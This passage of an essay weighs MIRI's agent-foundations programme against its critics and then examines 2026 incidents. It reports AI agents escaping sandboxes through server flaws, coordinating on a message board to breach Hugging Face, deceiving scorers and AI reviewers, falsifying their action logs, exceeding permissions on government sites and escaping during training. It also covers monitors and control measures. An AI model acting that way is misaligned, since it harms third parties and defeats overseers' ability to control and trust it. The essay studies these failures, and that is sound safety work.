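| Ordinary patients, under either belief | 40% | 60% |
| Fixed blood pressure, if the AI has the first belief | 20% | 80% |
| Fixed blood pressure, if the AI has the second belief | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose the second treatment for the new patients if it has the first belief, and the first treatment if it has the second belief. No amount of data from ordinary patients can show which belief it has. The data only require the AI to believe that the second treatment's advantage is between −40 and +80 percentage points, which allows either choice.

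In other cases an observer can do better. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the evidence rules out at least one of its possible actions, and strongly predictable if it rules out all but one. They derive an exact condition for each. Prediction tends to be easier if the new situation was already common when people observed the agent, for instance if most of the ordinary patients had blood pressure at the fixed level. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if it rules out the dangerous action.

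This is consistent with the theorem that robust agents learn the true causes. If the medical AI made good decisions after every possible change, it would have to have the correct belief about blood pressure, and doctors who knew the correct belief could predict its choice. But the doctors are still trying to find out whether it makes good decisions after every change. They could test it on simulated patients with fixed blood pressure, or look for the belief inside the network.

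## Do learning systems make the theory irrelevant?

AI companies train agents without specifying what good reasoning is. Critics of MIRI have argued that a theory of ideal reasoning would therefore not apply to the agents people build, and that there are other ways to make those agents safe.

Daniel Dewey gave a detailed version of this objection in 2017, after a long attempt to reconstruct MIRI's case. He agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, but he doubted that better accounts of the same kind would help build a safe AI.

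### Has an ideal model ever fixed a real system?

Dewey thought MIRI was looking for complete axiomatic descriptions, in which researchers choose a few principles that seem right in themselves and derive from them everything about how a system should handle, say, uncertainty. He looked for cases where anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system, or to avoid one during design, but found none.

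Dewey's main examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, since they come very close to what MIRI wanted. By 2017, AIXI was 17 years old and Solomonoff induction was more than 50. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI hoped for much more.

Engineers would have to approximate an ideal reasoner, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The ideal might also use the wrong concepts. An engineer could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts the next word as a rough version of Solomonoff induction, but that description wouldn't help them work out what to change if the network kept misreading sarcasm. Dewey allowed that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough, and he thought a successful attempt was most likely to change his mind.

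Nate Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already had, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through sequences of moves. He preferred to cite Thomas Bayes on probability, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing on computing, and Judea Pearl on cause and effect. None of them designed a modern AI system, but engineers use their concepts to work out what a system should do and why a method fails.

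The machine learning agenda by Taylor and colleagues mentions a case where Bayesian theory, an account of ideal belief, helped with a fault in neural networks even though the networks weren't designed around it. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and may label a picture with high confidence even when it is unlike anything in their training data. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, can approximate a Bayesian method. An engineer can therefore leave dropout on after training, show the network the same picture many times, and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty.

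One of Dewey's commenters offered a comparison from ordinary software. Suppose two processes both read a bank balance of $100, each adds a $10 deposit, and each writes back $110. One deposit has vanished. Programmers use temporal logic to state exactly what such a system must do over time, for instance that every process which requests access to the account eventually gets it:

$$\Box\,(\text{request} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{access})$$

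The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some later moment". The formula leaves out almost everything about the program, including its speed and what it displays, but it can help programmers avoid a serious kind of error. A theory of agency might supply similar requirements for part of an AI.

These examples are reasonable evidence that abstract theory can be useful in real systems. They don't show that anyone has used a complete description in the way Dewey asked about, or that the theory is necessary.

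### Dewey's probabilities

Dewey put rough numbers on his doubts:

| What he was estimating | His figure |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| A mature theory would significantly help people align AI, if they did little other alignment research | about 20% |
| A mature theory would significantly help, given the other research people could do | about 10% |

He reached 20% by combining his doubts about whether the theory would apply with its limited support among AI researchers. He then halved this to 10% because he expected other research to do much of the same work. He considered 10% the relevant figure for deciding how much to fund.

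Dewey judged each number separately. He was also about 75% confident that other research was more promising. If that had meant a 75% chance, independent of everything else, that other research would make the theory redundant, his final figure would have been 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. His 10% is consistent with the theory helping alongside other research, or being more useful in cases where that research fails.

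MIRI claimed that nobody could align an advanced AI without its theory, which is much stronger than claiming that the theory would help. If MIRI was right, a mature version of the theory would presumably help a great deal. So someone who gives only a 10% chance that it would help can't give much more than a 10% chance that it is indispensable, unless they think alignment might fail even with the theory.

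Dewey based much of his 25% on the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems are still large neural networks, so by his reasoning the figure should now be lower.

Dewey still wanted enough of the research to continue for people to find out whether MIRI's views were closer to the truth than his. He thought it would be wrong to give that only a 1% chance. One reader thought that a 10% chance of being decisive for humanity's survival would justify putting every available researcher on the problem. Dewey was more cautious because he thought money spent elsewhere would do more to bring new people into AI safety.

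### What the outside reviewers thought

Dewey's point about the lack of support drew on an unusually thorough review. In 2016 his employer, Open Philanthropy, examined five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's work on getting a proof-checking program to reason about its own logic. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, one graduate student and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

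The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, meaning the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario now matters most, because the leading systems of 2026 come from deep learning.

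Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000 instead, partly in recognition of MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest to date.

Some of the reviewers' criticisms concerned relevance as well as quality. One reviewer pointed out that a reasoner can miss a pattern and still be safe if it knows how unsure it should be. A reasoner guaranteed to find every pattern eventually could be dangerous before it does. The reviewer wanted research on whether a particular system, as it stands, behaves reasonably.

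The reviewer's example was Q-learning, a common method for training agents, which tends to overestimate how good an agent's situation is. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the agent takes the higher estimate as the value of its best option, it gets 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Double Q-learning fixes this by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value, which brings the average to 0. Researchers found this fix by studying a particular learning method, without needing a general theory of agency.

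Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected the machine learning community to do it anyway. He conceded that neither of two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling by itself. One gave a method that respected logical relations between statements, and the other a method that learned from patterns. MIRI cared about them because the simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction.

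Logical induction, which became the agenda's best-known theorem, was the fifth result in the review, but no outside academic assessed it then because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2017 with $3.75 million over three years, largely because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", but on balance its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

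A commenter on Dewey's post noted that the four advisers might share a blind spot, since all of them either came from machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment. This concern applies less to Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's approach himself and was the most optimistic of the four about it. Dewey also observed that AI researchers had taken up other MIRI topics, such as value specification, which makes prejudice against MIRI less likely. On the other hand, he believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

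Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned before the review that difficult proofs were a sign of researchers "flailing around" in a confusing subject. He expected the techniques that eventually worked to have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He may be right, but if hard results suggest confusion and good results look obvious, outsiders have very little to judge the work by. The reviews are good evidence that the work hadn't persuaded capable people by 2016, but weaker evidence about whether its subject matters.

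### Learning to reason from people

Dewey preferred other research mainly because people might be able to train an AI to reason as they do. Ordinary training rewards a network only for its results. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning itself, by having the system match human demonstrations or earn human approval for each step.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to cut its costs. A network rewarded only for the final budget might learn to turn away the sickest patients. If people trained the system on its reasoning instead, it would have to propose turning those patients away as a step, and the people overseeing it would object. It could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult someone before acting. Researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning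 in advance, because the system would learn the rules of thumb that people use when they aren't sure of the right theory.

Christiano, whose writing inspired the proposal, argued that the system wouldn't need to understand people very well, because even a very vague grasp of human preferences is enough to see that the user would not approve of being killed. He compared the correct interpretation of those preferences to the centre of a large crater. A system that landed anywhere inside would ask people what they wanted and avoid manipulating them, and so would gradually move towards the centre. If he is right, building such a system requires much less precision than reaching the Moon does in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

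However, a system could understand what people want without being motivated to do it, just as a fraudster may understand a victim very well without wanting to help. When a reader asked whether any powerful AI would understand human preferences, Dewey thought it extremely likely, but he saw the main difficulties as motivation and the reliability of what the system learned. The crater helps only if training gives the system some reason to act on what it understands.

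Christiano also had a plan for going beyond human ability. A person can spend an hour on a task and then train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI, or many copies of it, can then spend an hour on a harder task and train a successor to do that in milliseconds. People would check only a small share of decisions, but they could spend a day on one that the AI made in a second. If each system is aligned and trains an aligned successor, later systems could become much more intelligent than people while still reasoning in ways people would endorse.

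Readers objected that small errors could build up from one system to the next. If each handover had a 1% chance of failure, 20 in a row would succeed only about 82% of the time. They also argued that people may be fairly safe only because they can't think very fast or remember very much, in which case speeding up human reasoning could make it dangerous, and that if the overseers forbid some powerful but risky technique, a less careful competitor can use it and get ahead. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's mainly because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

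Christiano answered that his plan was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticise. He also argued that MIRI would eventually face most of the same problems. Solomonoff induction and logical inductors also learn from data, and can fail in similar ways to neural networks. This is a strong reply, because researchers who had the theory would still need to solve the reliability problems of learning. He concluded that researchers should start with the problems both approaches share, and leave matters such as decision theory for later.

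If this approach worked, it would refute the foundations-first claim by producing a trustworthy superhuman agent without a theory of agency. In 2017 that was still a hope. Christiano himself had noted that it was not clear whether sufficiently reliable learning was possible, and Dewey thought parts of MIRI's research, such as logical uncertainty, might still turn out to be prerequisites. The good behaviour of today's chatbots does not settle the matter, because developers have mostly rewarded them for answers and completed tasks, whereas the proposal was to approve the reasoning that led to those results.

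### Waiting for the warning signs

As a fallback, Dewey expected researchers to learn from failures in earlier systems whether they needed the theory. He granted that the failures might be too rare or come too late, or that researchers might not connect them to a missing piece of theory.

That last possibility is easy to underestimate because a single failure can have several plausible explanations. Suppose a purchasing agent misleads its manager about a late shipment. One engineer might blame a badly chosen reward, another might blame examples of lying in the training data, and a third might say that nobody understands how an agent represents its overseer's beliefs. Each could propose a fix that stops this particular lie. The incident would show that something is wrong, but it would take a long series of failed fixes to suggest that the lack of a theory was the cause.

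Soares worried instead about time. He thought that methods for directing a system's reasoning at the right problem would be especially hard to build from scratch late in development. If a theory takes 20 years and the warning comes two years before the dangerous system, people will learn too late what they needed. But this is a reason to think the theory is necessary only for someone who already expects the easier repairs to fail.

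### Networks that learned from human writing

Most of these arguments predate large language models. Critics such as Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose have since objected more broadly that the trained networks people now use have little in common with the single-minded maximisers the theory describes. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, so it picks up a great deal of human judgement before anyone trains it to act.

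*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues forcefully for this view. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will produce AIs with alien goals. Barnett and his co-authors run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the comparison with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like upbringing, and they conclude that "You do get what you train for". For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone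 considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

This weakens the comparison with evolution, but direct control over the weights isn't direct control over goals. As Taylor points out, different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and the same is true of upbringing. If parents reward a child for sharing toys, the child may become generous or may learn to share only when adults are watching.

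Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares can interpret any good behaviour by an AI as pretence. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They note that language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because developers found problems and patched them, without a general solution to alignment. They expect this to continue because AIs will pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others.

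The objection that the theory predicts too little about present systems is fair, and it also applies to the foundations-first claim. The cookie example is weaker. People trust colleagues partly because they know a lot about human motives, including that almost nobody wants to poison their coworkers. They have no comparable experience with trained networks, which companies also train to appear friendly.

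Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy in 2016 and now runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, reached a similar conclusion about the theory. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) rejects the assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He argues that they inherit a vast range of humanlike motives from their training on text, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal. Some readers accused him of attacking a straw man, though a commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, defended him.

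Taylor's version of the argument requires only that a system is good at choosing actions by their consequences and that its goals don't match human interests. The system doesn't need to have a single narrow goal. Ambitious people have many motives, and some have still seized power. Humanlike motives would make an AI easier to predict, but they wouldn't guarantee that it is safe.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, offers a more careful version of the optimistic case. He notes that evolution couldn't have made people care about genetic fitness directly, since nobody had that concept until recently. Language models, however, learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so training could shape their motives around those concepts. He also argues that anyone who counts an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count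 good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier.

Carlsmith still thinks that the motives of future AIs may be quite alien. He accepts that if a powerful enough AI pursued goals for the distant future that were even slightly wrong, the result could be worthless to people. He wants to avoid building that kind of agent and instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, whatever they could achieve with it. Such a refusal can work even if the AI's reasons for it are odd, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it identifies cats in a way no human would.

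This directly challenges MIRI's emphasis on precision, because it makes alignment tolerant of error. But Carlsmith doesn't claim to have shown that the refusal would hold. An AI might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't forbid, or behave well only because it knows it is in training. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs that have strange motives and are smarter than people, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

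### Does approval in training carry over?

Defenders of MIRI can reply that learning puts the important reasoning inside trained parts that nobody understands, which is what MIRI feared. For example, a company might train a network to predict which mathematical conjectures are true. The network would have to deal with logical uncertainty somehow, but its developers would understand logical uncertainty no better than before. This is a good defence of MIRI's worry, but it doesn't show that a theory of agency is the only remedy.

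Another reply is that good results in training may not carry over to new conditions. Statisticians can guarantee that a model that does well on its training examples will do about as well on new ones from the same source, but not on noticeably different ones. A network that can tell the two kinds apart could behave perfectly on every case people checked, and its training record would be the same however it behaved on the rest.

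Taylor and colleagues report a harmless example. A laboratory trained a classifier to identify insects on microscope slides, and it became remarkably accurate. The researchers had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the classifier had learned to tell them apart by the size of the air bubbles. A person approving its answers would have found nothing wrong until someone made a slide whose bubbles were the size associated with a different insect.

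The problem is worse for work that people can't easily check. Taylor calls a task a learning problem if people could score the result with less than about two weeks of labour, as they could with a translated page. Deciding how to govern a country for 50 years doesn't meet that definition, so a developer would have to train the system on shorter tasks and hope its way of reasoning carried over. People sometimes manage this, as when they use physics they learned on Earth to make predictions about distant galaxies, but nobody has shown when a trained network will do the same.

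MIRI itself responded to these problems with research on learning systems. One of the eight topics in its 2016 agenda was how a learner could notice when its examples fit more than one explanation. In the insect case, the learner would keep both explanations, bubbles and body shape, and ask a person to label a slide for which the two predicted different labels. Existing methods could do this if the possible explanations were simple or if new cases resembled the old ones, but neither is likely for a powerful agent in the real world. Other topics included helping people judge a system's work and building systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough.

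Taylor and colleagues wanted very strong guarantees, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. A method that is right 95% of the time would make about 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and one could be enough to cause a disaster. Yet they treated highly reliable agent design as a separate programme and looked for ways to align systems built by machine learning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only a finished theory could work. Their agenda does restate one of the theory's problems, which is how to make a system pursue something in the world rather than the appearance of it on its sensors. Some of the theory's questions therefore still apply to learned systems, even if its idealised agents don't.

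### The case that theory is still necessary

Soares did defend the need for theory in his comments on the reviews. One reviewer had doubted that an AI would ever meet the logical obstacles to self-trust, because it would reason by rules of thumb and not by proof. Soares answered that rules of thumb probably won't work very well if they approximate something that wouldn't work. This reply would matter if trained networks approximate the ideal agents in MIRI's papers, but the critics deny that they do.

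He gave a more general argument as well. Let $f(a)$ be how good the universe would be if the AI took action $a$. The AI's whole task is then to find

$$\arg\max_a f(a)$$

Defining $f$ requires saying what "if the AI took action $a$" means, which is the problem of decision theory. The AI also has to reason under logical uncertainty to find an action that scores well without calculating every consequence. Soares worried that nobody knew how to do either properly, even in principle. He called a solid understanding of how an AI reasons abstractly "fairly indispensable" for adequate guarantees of safety.

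The formula describes the job of a designer who writes the reasoning by hand. A company that trains a network never writes down $f$, and the network may still choose well. The remaining claim is that people can't have adequate guarantees unless they understand how the system reasons. Dewey accepted a similar claim, but he didn't think the understanding had to come from a theory of ideal agents.

Soares agreed with the reviewers that, by default, people would not understand the reasoning of the first superhuman systems. Unlike them, he thought that aligning such systems would be much harder, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He imagined a shift as large as the one from hand-written expert systems to deep learning. If MIRI had brought that about, companies would be building agents whose reasoning the theory described, and Dewey's doubts about applicability would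 have mattered much less. Companies are training neural networks instead, so a defender of the theory now has to extend it to those networks or persuade the companies to build something else.

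## How reliable are agents built without such a theory?

Companies that train neural networks now have agents that can do difficult technical work. OpenAI tests its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require turning a known weakness in a program into a working attack. By July 2026 its models had together solved 700 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Companies built these agents before anyone had worked out how an ideal agent should reason. Soares had expected this to be possible, so the important question is whether people can trust the agents.

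### AI agents that repair other models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents train other models out of ten well-known kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how people score a task instead of doing what they wanted).

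For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. It then received a score, looked at what the other agents had found, and tried again. It could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

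On each safety test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test of honesty would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on three to five such tests. If a method closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three tests, its overall score would be the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 34%, while an ordinary average would give 47%. If it made no improvement on one test, its score would be zero, so an agent could not score well by concentrating on a single test.

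The leading methods improved all ten behaviours on a further test that the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all audits where another AI acted out situations designed to provoke the failure.

The repairs were partial. Chen and colleagues used single runs on sycophancy for comparison, and in those runs the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

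They also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck.

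In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had found about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. Soares and Fallenstein chose their research topics partly because they thought nobody could safely hand those problems to an AI. Chen and colleagues show that people can hand over some alignment work, at least where a test can determine whether the repair worked.

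AI monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and may have missed other cases. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans, and none of those attempts came near the top of the rankings.

These results are good evidence that engineers can reduce a failure once they can measure it. But Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no test, so the agents have nothing to improve. The team also didn't check whether the repairs survive long further training on other tasks. The reliability of agents built this way therefore depends largely on whether serious failures turn out to be ones that people have already learned to measure.

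### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access, but the agents could install software from a shared server. They found that they could leave messages for each other on the server and reach the internet through previously unknown security flaws in it. Bird and Layzell's circuit had similarly used something the experimenters overlooked, a radio signal from a nearby computer.

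METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. In five days they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

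The trouble began with 198 of the 898 tasks, which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Some were impossible because the weakness they named could not be exploited. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a secret string of characters as proof that its attack had worked. Within hours, the agents found a way to generate these strings without attacking anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the string, so hundreds of them looked for a way to deceive the scorer.

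Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Breaking into another company's systems did not improve their score, because OpenAI's version of the test lacked the check they were worried about and they could have cheated successfully with the strings they already had.

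### Had theorists expected this?

Much of this behaviour was of a kind MIRI had predicted. Soares's list of foreseeable failures included a system that misleads its programmers because it expects to achieve more that way. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts it examined had faked part of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials. Soares and Fallenstein had also expected an agent that gets its reward through observations to try to control those observations, which is close to what these agents tried to do to the scorer.

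Jessica Taylor had worried that misaligned systems would find ways to cooperate. On the message board, agents divided up the work, and some volunteered to gain information for the others by running experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Many collected passwords and access that might help the group, whatever their own tasks were.

In other parts of the episode, the agents behaved nothing like those in MIRI's papers. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this as unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. A message from a stranger with no authority would not have changed an ideal reasoner's mind. Agents also interfered with each other, argued about ethics and sometimes refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. This mixture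 of motives didn't make the agents safe, but it is closer to what Amodei expected from models that learn from human writing than to the motives of a single-minded maximiser.

MIRI also has to share the credit for foreseeing reward hacking, because engineers had already learned from experience about the problem that theorists predicted by argument. Ten years earlier, OpenAI had watched an agent in a boat-racing game keep circling to collect the same targets and never finish the race.

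### Bad goals or a badly run test?

OpenAI made many ordinary mistakes. It gave agents impossible tasks and a shared server, and it ran the tests without the safeguards and monitoring it used elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several early signs. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. After a more serious alarm on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing two days later.

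OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. So the company could probably have prevented this attack with tools it already had or was close to having.

But these mistakes only gave the agents an opportunity. METR found that the agents knew the attack was wrong and outside their task, and that they joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the board. An average over all of them would make the agents look reliable and hide how often they joined the attack when they had the opportunity.

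Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, which it copied, and it received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings in forbidden ways during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common.

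The behaviour depended heavily on context, though whether to call it a bad goal or a bad habit is partly a matter of words. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives its customers, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. A 100-fold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might have been enough, because in July hundreds of agents often used a discovery that a single agent had made.

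Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its explanation of how training caused the behaviour. METR had called for investigations that would trace such incidents to particular training runs, as The Decoder reported, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover this. METR's three investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI to read transcripts that were far too long for people to read in that time.

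### Would a theory of agency have prevented it?

None of MIRI's existing theorems would have stopped the attack. Many of these agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so the better beliefs that logical induction promises would not have helped. Tiling theorems are about an agent's motives for changing itself or its successors, which was not the problem here.

A better decision theory might even have made things worse. Functional decision theory favours cooperation between copies, and the agents behind most of the attack were copies of one model. Their cooperation let them do things that probably none of them could have done alone.

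MIRI hasn't solved the most relevant problem in its agenda, which is how to make an agent pursue an outcome in the world and not merely the appearance of it. The agents could have reported that their tasks were impossible, but they tried to make the tasks look solved instead. If engineers had known how to give a trained network the goal of either attacking the program as intended or admitting failure, the agents would have had no reason to deceive the scorer or access Hugging Face.

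OpenAI is trying to train this behaviour directly. It is expanding its use of graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward the agent for stopping safely when a task is broken. MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda also included research on systems that stop once they have done well enough.

OpenAI lacks a strong reason to expect the lesson to carry over to situations unlike the training tasks. An agent might learn to give up on broken software tasks but not on a broken negotiation. A theory of how training shapes behaviour, like the one AISI wants, would address this more directly than a theory of how an ideal agent reasons.

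### Other failures in 2026

On 20 July, the day it connected the attack with its own agents, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different failure. Some OpenAI staff had been using a model designed for long tasks. The model did things that none of the company's pre-release tests had caught, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

Part of the cause was poor memory. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company reports that the actions they missed were minor.

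In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, and another in which agents used access keys they had found to collect data from the Department of Education. All of the data was public. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

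On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the shutdown mechanism failed. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months.

The evidence on these three failures allows at least a rough diagnosis:

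| Failure | Had MIRI foreseen this kind? | Apparent cause | Closest theoretical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions during long tasks | Yes, in that the agent put its task ahead of its limits | Partly forgotten instructions | None, since ideal agents don't forget |
| Government websites | Yes, in that people leave obvious limits out of their instructions | OpenAI was still reviewing the incidents in September | Value specification |
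| Escape during training | Yes, in that the agent used something its makers had overlooked | A configuration error, and an agent willing to use it | Giving an agent no motive to get round restrictions |

The memory failure shows the risk of inferring too much from behaviour. An agent that has forgotten a rule may behave exactly like one that doesn't care about it, but the forgetful agent needs a better memory rather than different motives. The other two failures are closest to problems of value specification and error tolerance, not highly reliable agent design.

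### From repairs to safety cases

OpenAI responded to these failures almost entirely with engineering. In August it described its safeguards, which covered monitoring, alignment training and security. It had paused some of its training to put them in place, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also required a set of alignment tests on Astra, its next major model, before more of its staff could use it.

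After the escape in September, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes the artificial internet that replaced it, which has its own search index, copies of web pages and a message board, so agents can practise without reaching any outside system.

The company also built a central control system. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software that runs a model needs this system's permission before it produces each answer. Staff or an AI monitor can withdraw permission, which stops the model within 35 seconds. Agents could send five or six messages in that time at the average rate of July's message board. The models also stop if the control system breaks down.

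Under the new rules, any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries developed the practice long before AI companies took an interest in it.

In 2024, Anthropic sketched what safety cases for AI might look like. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, and wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. This partly answers Soares and Fallenstein, who asked for an explanation of why a particular system should be expected to do its job. A safety case has to include that explanation, but it can be based on tests and engineering instead of the theory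 they hoped for.

A simplified safety case for a training run might use OpenAI's three kinds of safeguard. An agent does harm outside the company only if it tries to, gets out of its sandbox, and escapes notice until it is too late:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{gets out} \mid \text{tries}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{gets out})$$

If each of these probabilities were 1%, the risk would be one in a million. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to falsify the records of its escape. If that made the last probability close to 1, the risk would be about one in 10,000. In July the agents worked on escaping and falsifying records at the same time. METR found altered entries in the transcripts it received, although OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

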